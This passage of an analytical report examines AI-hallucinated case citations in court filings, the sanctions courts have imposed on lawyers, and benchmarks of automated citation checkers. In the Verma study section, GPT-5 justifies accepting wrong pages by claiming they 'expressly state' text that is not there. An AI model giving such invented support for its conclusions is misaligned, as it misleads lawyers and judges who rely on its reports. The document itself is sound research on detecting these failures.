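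The comparison with Agloe works better for legal rules than for cases. The Eleventh Circuit never decided *Varghese*, and no number of citations can change that. But if a judge follows an invented holding, the resulting decision is real, and later lawyers can cite it without mentioning the fake. Their citation would pass both an existence check and a support check. The *Mirror of Justices* had a similar influence, since the judges in *Bebb* could discount the *Mirror* and still follow Coke. The California and Georgia orders did not spread invented holdings this way. They came from trial courts, whose rulings bind no other court, and appeals courts exposed the false cases in both.

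The evidence on *Varghese* is reassuring. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times according to Shepard's, or 265 according to KeyCite. Only one other court had cited *Varghese*, and that was the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher*, where Elrod used it as an example of a nonexistent case. Neither database links it. (Elrod's account of *Mata* has a citation error of its own. It gives page 151 of a decision that begins on page 443, probably for 451.)

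But *Varghese* is about the easiest fake case to avoid. It made news around the world, and anyone who searches for the name will quickly learn that it is fake. Its text has a watermark, and the database companies dealt with it by hand within days. An obscure fake has none of these protections. As The Volokh Conspiracy notes, many hallucinations never appear in any ruling on Westlaw, and a lawyer who copies one from a filing will find no warning.

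The count also covers only citations by courts. *Varghese* could have appeared in any number of later briefs without affecting it.

In academic publishing, an obscure fake did spread. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a nonexistent paper that had collected 43 citations and its own Google Scholar entry, although a language model may not have been the source. Google Scholar can create an entry for a work just because other papers cite it, so a fake can spread more easily there than on Westlaw, where users expect to open the decision and read it.

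A fairer test of Frohock's argument would be to search later opinions and briefs for the names and citations of invented cases that appear in little-known rulings, such as those in Charlotin's database. This search would still miss fakes that nobody has identified, which are the most likely to spread.

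## Fines, suspensions and filing rules: do they deter?

Anyone with Westlaw can look up a case in a minute or two, so most of the lawyers on Charlotin's list could have caught their false citations before filing. Courts impose sanctions partly to make other lawyers check theirs. Since 2025 some judges have gone beyond fines and removed lawyers from cases or suspended them, sometimes because they think fines have failed to deter. The evidence that fines have failed is weaker than these judges suggest, although there are other good reasons for some of the harsher penalties.

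### The duties that sanctions enforce

Rule 11, under which Castel imposed the $5,000 penalty in *Mata*, requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before signing a filing. Judges ask what a reasonable lawyer would have checked at the time, so sincerely believing a fake case is real is no defense, though courts disagree about whether a judge who acts without a request from the other side must also find bad faith. The rule limits punishment to what is needed to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position.

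Lawyers also owe courts a duty of candor. They may not knowingly make a false statement of law to a judge, or leave one uncorrected after they find out it is false. Fucile's *Fessing Up*, a column for Washington State lawyers, traces this rule to a canon that the American Bar Association adopted in 1908. Because the rule covers only what lawyers know to be false, a lawyer who files a fake case without checking might not break it until he learns the truth and keeps quiet.

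Courts also have an inherent power to control their proceedings and discipline the lawyers who appear before them, even where no written rule covers the conduct. The Supreme Court has told judges to use this power with restraint, and they usually have to find bad faith or its equivalent.

### *Johnson v. Dunn*

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the Northern District of Alabama had to rely on inherent power alone. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. Dunn's lawyers worked for Butler Snow, a large firm that Alabama hires for prison cases. In May 2025 they filed two routine motions, one for permission to question Johnson under oath and one to make him answer questions and hand over documents.

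William Cranford drafted both motions, and his supervisor, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and filed the motions. William Lunsford, the head of the group, skimmed one motion and did not review the other, though his name was on both. Five citations were false. Johnson's lawyers reported them eight days after the first motion, and Dunn's lawyers admitted the error four days later.

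Rule 11 did not apply because it exempts motions about the exchange of evidence before trial. Its drafters expected other rules to address misconduct in those motions, but Manasco found that those rules don't cover false statements of law. She also doubted that Alabama's candor rule applied, since nobody had checked the citations and two of the three lawyers did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT. She held that the lawyers' indifference was extreme enough to amount to bad faith.

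On July 23, 2025, Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. She also required them to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. She did not fine them. If fines and embarrassment worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite." In most of the earlier cases she reviewed, the fines were between $500 and $5,000.

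She also had reasons that don't depend on deterrence. In her view, a small fine does not reflect how serious it is to invent law, and a lawyer who makes false statements in a case should lose the chance to take part in it. She could not count on clients to punish their lawyers either, since the Alabama attorney general's office told her that Lunsford was still its "counsel of choice".

The firm argued that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty for it. She reasoned that a lighter penalty would encourage lawyers who are already confident in their conclusions to use AI without checking. This seems right, because those lawyers are the most likely to ask a chatbot for a supporting citation and not verify it. Reeves, for example, wanted authority for the proposition that boilerplate objections don't work, which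 hardly anyone would dispute.

Manasco decided not to suspend the lawyers, because an audit had found no other fabrications. Butler Snow had paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to review the federal filings the group had made in Alabama since April 2023. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings.

### Suspensions and lost cases

On June 3, 2026, in *LNU v. Blanche*, three Ninth Circuit judges suspended two immigration lawyers from practicing before their court for six months and fined them $2,500 each. Mike Sethi had signed an opening brief for three asylum seekers that cited *Eduardo v. Garland* and *Lay v. Holder*, neither of which exists. The government's lawyers did not point this out. William Rounds, who worked with Sethi, discovered the problem while preparing for oral argument.

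Sethi then told the court that the two citations were "typographical errors" for *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Those cases are real, but they have different volume and page numbers and do not support what the brief said. At the argument Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, and a few minutes later conceded that it was possible. The judges wrote that they might have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they first corrected the brief. (The asylum seekers won their appeal anyway.)

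Five days later, Judge Sharion Aycock of the Northern District of Mississippi removed every lawyer on both sides of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city over unpaid legal fees. His lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, had cited two nonexistent cases in a brief she wrote with an AI drafting program. The city's lawyer, Kathryn Williams, had cited four in two filings, one of which contested how much the city's lawyers owed for an earlier mistake in the same case. Neither side had noticed the other's fake citations before Aycock did.

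Aycock barred Wilson and Williams from appearing in her district for two years and fined them $2,500 and $3,500. Williams said the software she had relied on was built for the states where her firm usually practiced, which did not include Mississippi. She had also broken her firm's rule about checking AI output. In Wilson's case, Aycock pointed to a pattern of false statements across several filings and did not believe Wilson's claim that she had never heard of hallucinated cases. Aycock cancelled the trial, which had been set for March 2026, and both clients had to look for new lawyers.

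The client lost much more in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York. Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, had already cited nonexistent cases when a co-defendant's lawyer reported another false citation in August 2025. Law360's *Atty Apologizes For Citation Error In IP Dispute* (2025) quotes his apology for a "clerical error". On February 5, 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla struck Affable's filings and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on the trademark claims.

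The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) quotes Failla's finding that Feldman was "not dissuaded by Court orders or the threat of sanctions". It adds that Affable's remedy would presumably be to sue Feldman for malpractice. Failla also awarded fees to the opposing lawyers, according to LexBlog. In October 2026, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer whose description fits Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use, Law360 reported in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already ended the lawyer's case as a sanction, and said the lawyer had given the others the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

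English judges can threaten lawyers with a more serious sanction, contempt of court, which can lead to prison. In *Ayinde*, a housing case against a London council, a trainee barrister cited five authorities that did not exist, and the claimant's side tried to dismiss them as "cosmetic errors". The first judge made the claimant's lawyers pay some of the costs themselves. D'Avola explains in *The Curious Case of the Cases That Were Not* that two senior judges then considered whether to begin contempt proceedings. On June 6, 2025, they held that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided against them because of her circumstances. They warned other lawyers not to treat that leniency as a precedent.

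Penalties have not grown everywhere. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal in a murder case included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The Alabama lawyers were removed from their case for a false citation about boilerplate objections, which is arguably less serious than false testimony in a murder case.

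### Concealment and the typing-error excuse

Lawyers caught with a fake case often call it a typing error. Sethi and Feldman did, and so did Bonar in the California pet custody case. The excuse is attractive because courts forgive genuine slips. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit left typing errors and sloppy citations out of its count of misstatements.

A court can test the excuse by reading the case that the lawyer supposedly meant to cite, which ought to support the point. In the Fourth Circuit's *In re Nwaubani* (2026), a lawyer named Eric Nwaubani said that he had meant to cite other cases in place of three that did not exist. One of the substitutes concerned an injury at a horse farm, although his client's appeal was about employment discrimination. The judges concluded that a reasonable lawyer would have found the errors. (A notice from the court's disciplinary panel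 had an error too. It listed one of Nwaubani's real substitutes as a fake.)

Most judges say that honesty reduces the penalty, but it has not always done so. Fucile describes two cases from 2024 in which lawyers apologized promptly, with different results. The table adds three later cases.

| Case | What the lawyers did when challenged | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *United States v. Cohen*, New York, 2024 | Apologized | None |
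| *Smith v. Farwell*, Massachusetts, 2024 | Apologized | $2,000 fine |
| *Johnson*, Alabama, 2025 | Admitted using ChatGPT within days and apologized | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to licensing authorities |
| *Nwaubani*, Fourth Circuit, 2026 | Denied using AI and offered substitutes | Public admonishment |
| *LNU*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Denied using AI and offered substitutes | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |

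Nwaubani's denials resembled those in *LNU*, but he received a much lighter penalty than Sethi and Rounds, and arguably a lighter one than the lawyers in *Johnson*, who had told the truth. This is partly because the Fourth Circuit did not decide whether he had used AI, so it did not find that he had lied about it.

The Ninth Circuit judges wrote that there is "no upside" to passing off a hallucination as a typing error, but that is true only if the court is likely to find out. Suppose that confessing costs a lawyer $2,000 for certain, and that a court sees through one false excuse in five. Lying is then cheaper on average unless the penalty for it is above $10,000. This is a good reason to punish concealment much more heavily than the original mistake and to keep the penalty for confessing low, though *Johnson* raised it.

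Sethi's later conduct suggests that the temptation is real. The Ninth Circuit had found a citation to the same nonexistent case, *Eduardo*, in another of his pending appeals. In that appeal he filed a notice calling the citation an error and replacing it with *Udo*, without saying that *Eduardo* did not exist.

### Supervisors, local lawyers and people without lawyers

Lawyers in a team tend to assume that someone else has checked the citations. At Butler Snow, Cranford did not check citations that came from his supervisors, and Lunsford expected whoever added a citation to have verified it. At Sethi's firm, unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments, and the lawyers who reviewed them did "not normally vet citations." The Ninth Circuit called this "an extraordinary confession." In both cases the judges held that whoever signs a filing is responsible for it, whether the false citation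 came from a supervisor or a subordinate.

Firms have fared better than individual lawyers. Rule 11 normally makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but it did not apply in *Johnson*, so Manasco could sanction Butler Snow only for something close to bad faith. She released the firm because it had warned its lawyers about AI since June 2023 and had required written permission and full checks before they used it for research. The English judges in *Ayinde* went further, demanding that the people who run firms and barristers' chambers take preventive measures. They said courts would ask in future cases whether those leaders had done so.

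An out-of-state lawyer usually needs a court's permission to appear in a single case, with a local lawyer as sponsor. The sponsor may do little except sign, but can still be penalized for not checking the filings. In *Withers*, Mark McClinton had let Williams add his signature to filings he had not read, and Shauncey Ridgeway discussed Wilson's drafts with her but did not look up the cases. Aycock found both of them careless rather than dishonest, fined them $1,000 each and removed them from the case. Ridgeway was penalized even though she had audited all of her side's filings and reported herself to the Mississippi Bar.

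A Delaware magistrate judge was more forgiving. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions for two lawyers but none for the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility. Aycock's approach gives sponsors a stronger reason to read the brief. Sponsors who can avoid sanctions by pointing to a late draft have less reason to ask for an earlier one.

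Most of the American cases on Charlotin's list involve self-represented litigants, whom the new penalties mostly can't affect because they have no license to suspend and no future clients to lose. Rule 11 does apply to any "unrepresented party", but the factors Aycock listed for choosing a sanction include legal training and ability to pay, which usually favor a lighter penalty for someone without a lawyer.

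Courts can still reject self-represented litigants' arguments or order them to pay. In New York's *LeTennier* appeal, the court fined the lawyer $5,000 for the hallucinations. It also ordered the lawyer and the client, who had filed several motions himself, to pay $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal, according to NYSBA. In England, a former solicitor named Bandla cited about 25 nonexistent cases when he challenged the decision to strike him off. D'Avola reports that the judge threw out his grounds of appeal and ordered him to pay costs. The threat of losing the case may be the strongest deterrent for such litigants, but it deters only those who know that a chatbot can invent cases.

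### Rules that require verification

Some states have tried to make the duty to check citations more explicit. Florida's 2026 rule requires filers to verify the authorities they cite. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, according to Demir. California's State Bar has proposed amending the rule on candor to include a duty to verify authorities.

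Lawyers already have to verify their citations, but Manasco's difficulty in *Johnson* shows that an explicit rule can still help. A rule that covers every filing leaves no gap for motions about evidence. It can also make carelessness easier to punish, because a lawyer who falsely certifies that he has checked his citations knows that the certification is false, even if he believes that the cases are real. Texas's wording would be less useful here if it requires lawyers to state only that nothing is fabricated, because a careless lawyer could sincerely believe that.

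The Ninth Circuit applied a strict version of this idea to Sethi's firm. For two years, the firm's lawyers must state under penalty of perjury whether they used AI, name the tool, and certify that the signer reviewed the filing and that its citations and quotations refer to existing authority.

Some lawyers ignore the rules meant to prevent fabricated citations. The judge in *Hill v. Workday* (2026) already had a standing order about AI and fictitious citations when two lawyers filed a brief with false or misleading ones. Reeves and Williams broke their own firms' rules, and Sethi and Rounds said their firm had banned AI altogether. These examples make rules look less effective than they are, because a lawyer who follows the rule and deletes a fake case before filing leaves no public record. But the examples still show that experienced partners will break a rule they know about, perhaps because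 nobody checks whether they follow it.

### Did fines fail?

Fines could have prevented many false citations even as the total rose. Cities keep issuing parking tickets, yet few people conclude that the tickets have no effect on how people park. Manasco inferred from the continuing cases that fines had failed, and the law firm Steptoe similarly wrote in June 2026 that modest fines "did not slow the spread." By Manasco's reasoning, removing lawyers from cases has failed too, since courts recorded hundreds more false filings after her order.

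Lawyers were also using AI much more. The Fourth Circuit noted in March 2026 that even Westlaw and LexisNexis now include generative AI, and that its use in legal work "may soon become the norm." More AI-assisted filings would produce more false citations even if each lawyer had become more careful. The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with false citations × share of those that courts catch and record

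Only the share of AI-assisted filings with false citations measures how careful lawyers are, though it also depends on how good the models are. American entries involving lawyers appeared about 2.3 times as fast in the first nine months of 2026 as in 2025. If AI-assisted filings doubled over that time and courts were just as likely to catch and record an error, the share with false citations rose by about 16 percent. If courts also became one and a half times as likely to do so, the share fell by more than a fifth. Nobody has measured the number of AI-assisted filings or the chance of an error being caught and recorded well enough to tell whether the share rose or fell.

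The reply is less convincing for the period before *Johnson*. Charlotin's list has about 15 times as many American entries involving lawyers for 2025 as for 2024, and AI-assisted filings are unlikely to have grown that much in one year. Better recording explains some of the increase, because Charlotin did not start the list until April 2025, but it may not explain all of it. Manasco could therefore have been right that lawyers were not becoming more careful, though her argument does not prove it.

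Individual lawyers' cases provide more direct evidence, and some of it is discouraging. Wilson apologized to Aycock at a hearing on January 20, 2026, but on March 16 and 18 she filed two more documents with nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Aycock had not yet punished her, but the threat of punishment and the embarrassment of a public hearing did not stop her. Feldman also continued after warnings. These two are extreme examples, though, and Pfefferkorn found few repeat offenders in her sample. Either most lawyers stop after being caught once, or courts miss many of the repeat offenses.

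### The expected cost of not checking

A simple model of deterrence multiplies the penalty by the chance of being caught:

expected cost of a false filing = chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a lawyer's draft has 20 citations from the best GPT-4o release, which gives it a 22 percent chance of containing at least one false citation. If looking up each case takes two minutes, checking all 20 costs $200 of the lawyer's time at $300 an hour. Suppose also that a court catches one false filing in ten and punishes it with a $5,000 penalty.

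A false filing then has an expected cost of $500. But before checking, the lawyer doesn't know whether the draft contains a false citation, so skipping the check has an expected cost of 22 percent of $500, or $110. This is less than the $200 cost of the check, so a lawyer who cared only about money would skip it.

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected cost of a false filing | Expected cost of skipping the check |
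| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $5,000 | $500 | $110 |
| 10% | $39,000 | $3,900 | $858 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $2,500 | $550 |
| 50% | $39,000 | $19,500 | $4,290 |

With a 10 percent chance of detection, the check is worth its cost only if the penalty is above about $9,100. A $5,000 fine would be enough if courts caught at least 18 percent of false filings. Reading the cases is harder to encourage because, at 15 minutes each, it would cost $1,500, which is more than the expected cost of skipping the check in three of the four rows. This comparison understates the value of reading because it leaves out misquoted and misstated cases, which reading would also catch.

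With GPT-5.1, the chance of at least one false citation is 74 percent, and skipping the check has an expected cost of $370 even with the lower penalty and lower chance of detection. Lawyers have less to gain from checking when a model makes fewer mistakes, so courts might have to raise penalties as models improve to keep lawyers checking as often as before.

The full penalty can be much larger than the fine. In 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined lawyers in a case against Walmart $1,000 to $3,000 each. Calvert reports that when one of them, T. Michael Morgan, asked to appear in a Massachusetts case the next year, the judge refused because of what had happened in Wyoming. Lawyers who bill by the hour, unlike those paid only for winning, may also be able to charge the client for checking, which makes it cheaper for them than the example assumes.

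Nobody knows the chance of detection, so it is the least reliable number in the example. A case from the Eastern District of Pennsylvania gives a small hint. The judge found eight citation problems in a motion by IBSpot.com and held back an order about them until the other side had responded. The other side flagged one false quotation. An opponent who finds one problem in eight may still alert the court to a bad brief, but would probably miss the problem in a brief with only one.

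Deterrence also depends on lawyers weighing the risk. Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a search engine, so he would have seen no reason to check its citations, whatever the penalty. By 2026 few lawyers could plausibly say that, but many may still think their own tool or colleague is reliable. For them, a well-publicized order may matter more as a warning that the tool makes mistakes than as a threat.

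### What data would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from checking every citation in a random sample of court filings from each year since 2023, whether or not anyone had objected to it. Looking up 2,400 citations, about as many as Morgan Lewis reviewed, would take only 80 hours at two minutes each, though reading the cases would take 600. Researchers would also need to know how many of the filings involved AI. They could perhaps survey the lawyers anonymously, since lawyers who admitted using AI on the public docket could get into trouble.

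A falling error rate would still not prove that sanctions caused the fall, because the language models were changing too. To separate the effect of sanctions from that of better models, researchers could compare courts or judges that differ mainly in how harshly they punish. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so lawyers who draw a severe judge should otherwise resemble those who draw a lenient one. If lawyers before the severe judge file fewer false citations than the others after a well-known order, the penalty is the likely reason. This test could miss a deterrent effect that spreads to the whole court, so comparing neighboring districts would also help.

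The dockets for the same sample would show how many of its false citations anyone had questioned and how many led to a penalty, which would supply the missing number in the expected cost.

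## Automated citation checkers and their error rates

Cheap software for looking up citations could check every filing, making false citations more likely to be caught. Lawyers and courts can rely on it only as far as its recall (the share of false citations it flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are right) allow. In independent tests, the best checkers find nearly all invented cases, but they miss many wrong page numbers and raise many false alarms.

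### What a checker does

A full check has six steps:

1. Extract each citation from the text, along with the case name, any quotation and the legal point it supports.
2. Look up the volume and page in a database.
3. Compare the name in the brief with the name of the decision found there.
4. Search the decision for the quoted words and check which page they are on.
5. Compare the decision with the point the brief makes.
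6. Accept the citation, flag it as false, or abstain because the evidence is incomplete.

Ordinary code can look up a citation, but even comparing case names takes some judgment. A brief may cite *FOP Lodge No. 89 v. Prince George's County* while the database spells out *Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89*. A checker that requires identical names will flag this citation by mistake, and one that allows too much variation will miss a swapped name.

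The simplest tools only look up citations. Hicks describes one from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener. The tool takes one citation at a time and opens the case at that citation, if there is one. A version for programmers checks all the citations in a brief against more than 18 million in the database and flags those it can't find.

Liu and colleagues built a checker that attempts all six steps. It is an agent, a program in which a language model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Possible actions include looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching the web and searching the text of an opinion. After each action, the model updates a record that marks every citation, quotation and holding as correct, hallucinated or pending.

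One brief cited "*Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09" for two quoted phrases. OpenAI's GPT-5, running in the agent, looked up page 608 and found nothing. It then tried page 599, where *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* begins, and found both phrases in the opinion. CourtListener's copy had no page numbers, so the model left the page reference pending and did not flag it.

Another brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, which CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 found a federal court document on the web that cited the case, and accepted the citation. GPT-5 was right, but the method is risky because court documents can also cite fake cases. A checker using this method might have accepted *Twigg* after the San Diego court signed the order citing it.

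### The Princeton benchmark

To measure error rates, Liu and colleagues created LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them false. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers inserted errors into half of these. The other 300 come from an earlier study in which language models stated the main holding of a real case. The Princeton researchers checked all 300 on Westlaw and found only 42 correct, so most of the misstated holdings in the benchmark are real model errors.

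When the researchers changed a case's name or address, they changed it throughout the brief. Otherwise a checker could have found the error just by comparing two mentions of the same case.

The researchers tested the checkers on 390 of the texts. GPT-5 could take up to 30 steps on each. They also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic, with the Opus 4.8 model and a limit of 30 turns.

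| Kind of error | Number in full set | How it arose | GPT-5 recall | Claude Code recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonexistent case | 158 | Random numbers with a made-up reporter series | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 189 | Name or address of another real case | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 177 | Another page of the same decision | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 167 | Synonyms for one or two words | 95.2% | 71.7% |
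| Misstated holding | 416 | A model's rewording, or an error from the earlier study | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All | 1,107 | | 84.4% | 62.8% |

GPT-5 had a precision of 40.8 percent and Claude Code 76.1 percent. These percentages imply that GPT-5 caught about 265 of 314 false citations and raised roughly 385 false alarms, about one per text. Claude Code caught about 197 and raised about 60 false alarms. A lawyer checking a brief before filing might prefer GPT-5, since missing a fake can lead to a sanction and a false alarm takes a few minutes to check. A clerk screening hundreds of briefs might prefer Claude Code because it raises fewer false alarms.

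Access to a database helped a lot. Without tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2 percent of the errors. Tools raised recall for all five models that the researchers tested with and without them, but lowered precision for three. Chen and colleagues also tested models without lookup, asking them to find and correct errors in volume numbers, page numbers and reporter names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 44.9 out of 100, while SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, scored 75.6.

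The perfect scores on nonexistent cases probably overstate how well GPT-5 would do in practice. The researchers' fakes used reporter series that do not exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", so a checker can reject them by the series name alone, without a database. The fake citation for *Varghese* used a real series. The benchmark also lacks invented Westlaw numbers, which are harder to catch with a free database.

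GPT-5's low recall on wrong pages is partly due to free copies that lack the printed page numbers. The Princeton paper's conclusion describes misstated holdings as the hardest kind of error to detect, but five of the six systems did worse on wrong pages. A wrong page is the least harmful kind of error, since the decision may still support the argument.

The precision figures may be somewhat too low, because some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms about pages and holdings could be real mistakes by the lawyers. The researchers checked for such mistakes among the apparent false alarms about names, quotations and nonexistent cases, but not among those about pages and holdings.

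### Why the checkers failed

Many false alarms came from gaps in the database. Of the 132 genuine citations in the test texts that CourtListener could not match, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25.0 percent and Claude Code flagged 10.9 percent. Claude Code often searched for the content of the decision instead of its Westlaw number, which can find the right case but leaves the number unchecked.

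GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5 percent of the texts, and this accounted for 36.7 percent of the errors it missed. It also wasted steps by looking up the same citation more than once in 39.7 percent of the texts, usually after finding nothing. Sometimes it found a quotation, searched for it again in slightly different words, and became less certain when the second search failed.

Unreliable output caused another 30.6 percent of the misses. GPT-5 sometimes answered in the wrong format, stopped before it had checked every citation, or overlooked a quotation or holding that went with one. (The preprint still has a note saying "Update this" next to this passage, so the figure may change.)

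Whole briefs would be harder to check. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per text, or about 4.4 per citation. At that rate, the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected, which has more than 1,000 citations, would need over 4,000 steps. Splitting it into short excerpts would avoid the step limit but would not reduce the work.

Better software around the model can prevent some of these failures. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a free checker that two master's students built with IBM's Mellea framework. Programmers write rules for the model's output as ordinary code, and the framework repeats the request until the output follows them. This should fix badly formatted answers, though a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong. The tool takes about eight minutes per document. The team tested it on 26 real filings with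 false citations, and Georgia Tech calls it accurate but gives no recall or precision figures.

### When false citations are rare

About one citation in four in LePhantomCite is false. In real filings the share is probably much lower, which reduces precision even if the checker works just as well, because there are more genuine citations to raise false alarms about and fewer false ones to catch. If p is the share of citations that are false, r is recall, and f is the number of false alarms per genuine citation, then

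precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The Princeton results can be used to estimate f. If the test texts had the same share of false citations as the full set, 24.6 percent, then 246 of every 1,000 citations would be false and 754 genuine. GPT-5 would catch 208 of the false ones. At its precision of 40.8 percent, it would also wrongly flag about 301 genuine citations, or 40 per 100. The same calculation gives 6.4 per 100 for Claude Code.

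The table assumes that r and f stay the same in real filings and shows the expected results for 1,000 citations.

| Share false | GPT-5: caught / false alarms | GPT-5 precision | Claude Code: caught / false alarms | Claude Code precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24.6% (benchmark) | 208 / 301 | 41% | 155 / 49 | 76% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1's drafts) | 55 / 373 | 13% | 41 / 60 | 41% |
| 1% | 8 / 396 | 2% | 6 / 64 | 9% |

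If 1 percent of citations are false, 98 of every 100 flags from GPT-5 are false alarms. A brief with 20 genuine citations would get about eight flags from GPT-5 and one or two from Claude Code, so no judge could treat such a flag as evidence of misconduct.

A checker with such low precision can still save time. If each case takes 15 minutes to read, reading only the eight that GPT-5 flagged takes two hours instead of five and would catch most of the false citations. Reading only those that Claude Code flagged takes about 20 minutes but misses more than a third of the false citations.

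These estimates combine all kinds of error. A plain lookup in a nearly complete database would raise far fewer false alarms, but it would not catch false quotations or holdings.

### Checking whether the case supports the point

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) avoided the database problem by giving each model the text it needed. Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg and the New Jersey Institute of Technology, took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Verma left some unchanged and altered the rest by substituting an unrelated case, substituting another case cited in the same document, or changing only the page. The models read the paragraph and the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation gave no page, and answered whether the citation supported the point.

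The results below are for court opinions and cover five of the 14 model setups. The last column is the share of genuine citations that the model wrongly rejected.

| Model | Unrelated case caught | Case from same document caught | Wrong page caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
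| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |

All 14 setups caught at least 93 percent of the unrelated cases. They caught 37 to 61 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent of those in briefs. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower points, which would make a mismatch easier to see, but did not test this.

The models often accepted a page because it was on the right topic. In one example, the text quotes the phrase "statements must be analyzed in context" from a securities decision about Donald Trump's casino. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its explanation included a supporting sentence that is not on the page. About two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed came with an explanation of this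 kind, in which the page "expressly states" something it does not.

An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors, because in 92 percent of the missed examples with a quotation, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page. It makes sense to check quotations with code and use a language model only for questions that code can't answer.

Verma also tried stricter instructions, asking the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because its topic matched. GPT-5 then caught 68.8 percent of the wrong page numbers in citations to court opinions, up from 55.5 percent, but its false alarm rate rose from 11.6 to 16.9 percent. If 1 percent of citations had a wrong page, GPT-5 would catch about one more error per 1,000 citations with the new instructions and raise about 52 more false alarms.

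Three legal analysts judged samples from both collections, and their answers matched Verma's labels 88 percent of the time for opinions and 84 percent for briefs. Some of the altered citations may therefore be acceptable, and a checker that accepted them would be wrongly marked as making errors.

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested more directly whether models can detect false descriptions of a decision. Its 3,396 short claims concern 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. The decisions support a quarter of the claims, contradict half and do not address the rest. Seven models read each decision in full, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, sorted 97 percent of the claims correctly.

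The models had more trouble recognizing claims that the decision did not address than claims it contradicted. Across all seven models, 15.4 percent of the unaddressed claims were accepted as supported, compared with 4.3 percent of the contradicted ones. Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly half of the unaddressed claims. Mata's brief cited *Kaiser Steel* for a claim that the decision did not address.

The test is strict in places. One claim describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", while the decision gives only the number of the traffic law. Most of the models accepted the claim, presumably because they had learned what the law covers. Demir and Canbaz count accepting it as an error because the description is not in the decision, but the description would not mislead a judge.

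Gemini 3 Flash rejected supported claims at a rate that rounds to zero. Even if it wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of them, about two-thirds of its flags would be correct when only 1 percent of claims are unsupported, a far higher share than for either checker in the Princeton example. But its task was easier, because it had the full decision and only one short claim to check. It had also extracted the real examples on which the researchers based their claims, which could have helped it. The contrast with the Princeton results still suggests that checkers would raise fewer false alarms if they had complete texts.

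### Using a second model

Only 8 of the 3,396 claims fooled all seven models, so disagreement between two models is a good reason for a person to check a citation. Demir tested this idea in October 2026 on the multiple-choice questions that sometimes omitted the right holding. On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 18.4 percent of the questions. Accepting its answer only when a cheap second model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, gave the same one cut that share to 9.4 percent and raised the cost by only about 1 percent.

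The second model also raised the share of questions that went to a person even though the right holding was on the list, from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. If it is ten times worse, Demir's illustrative figure, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person.

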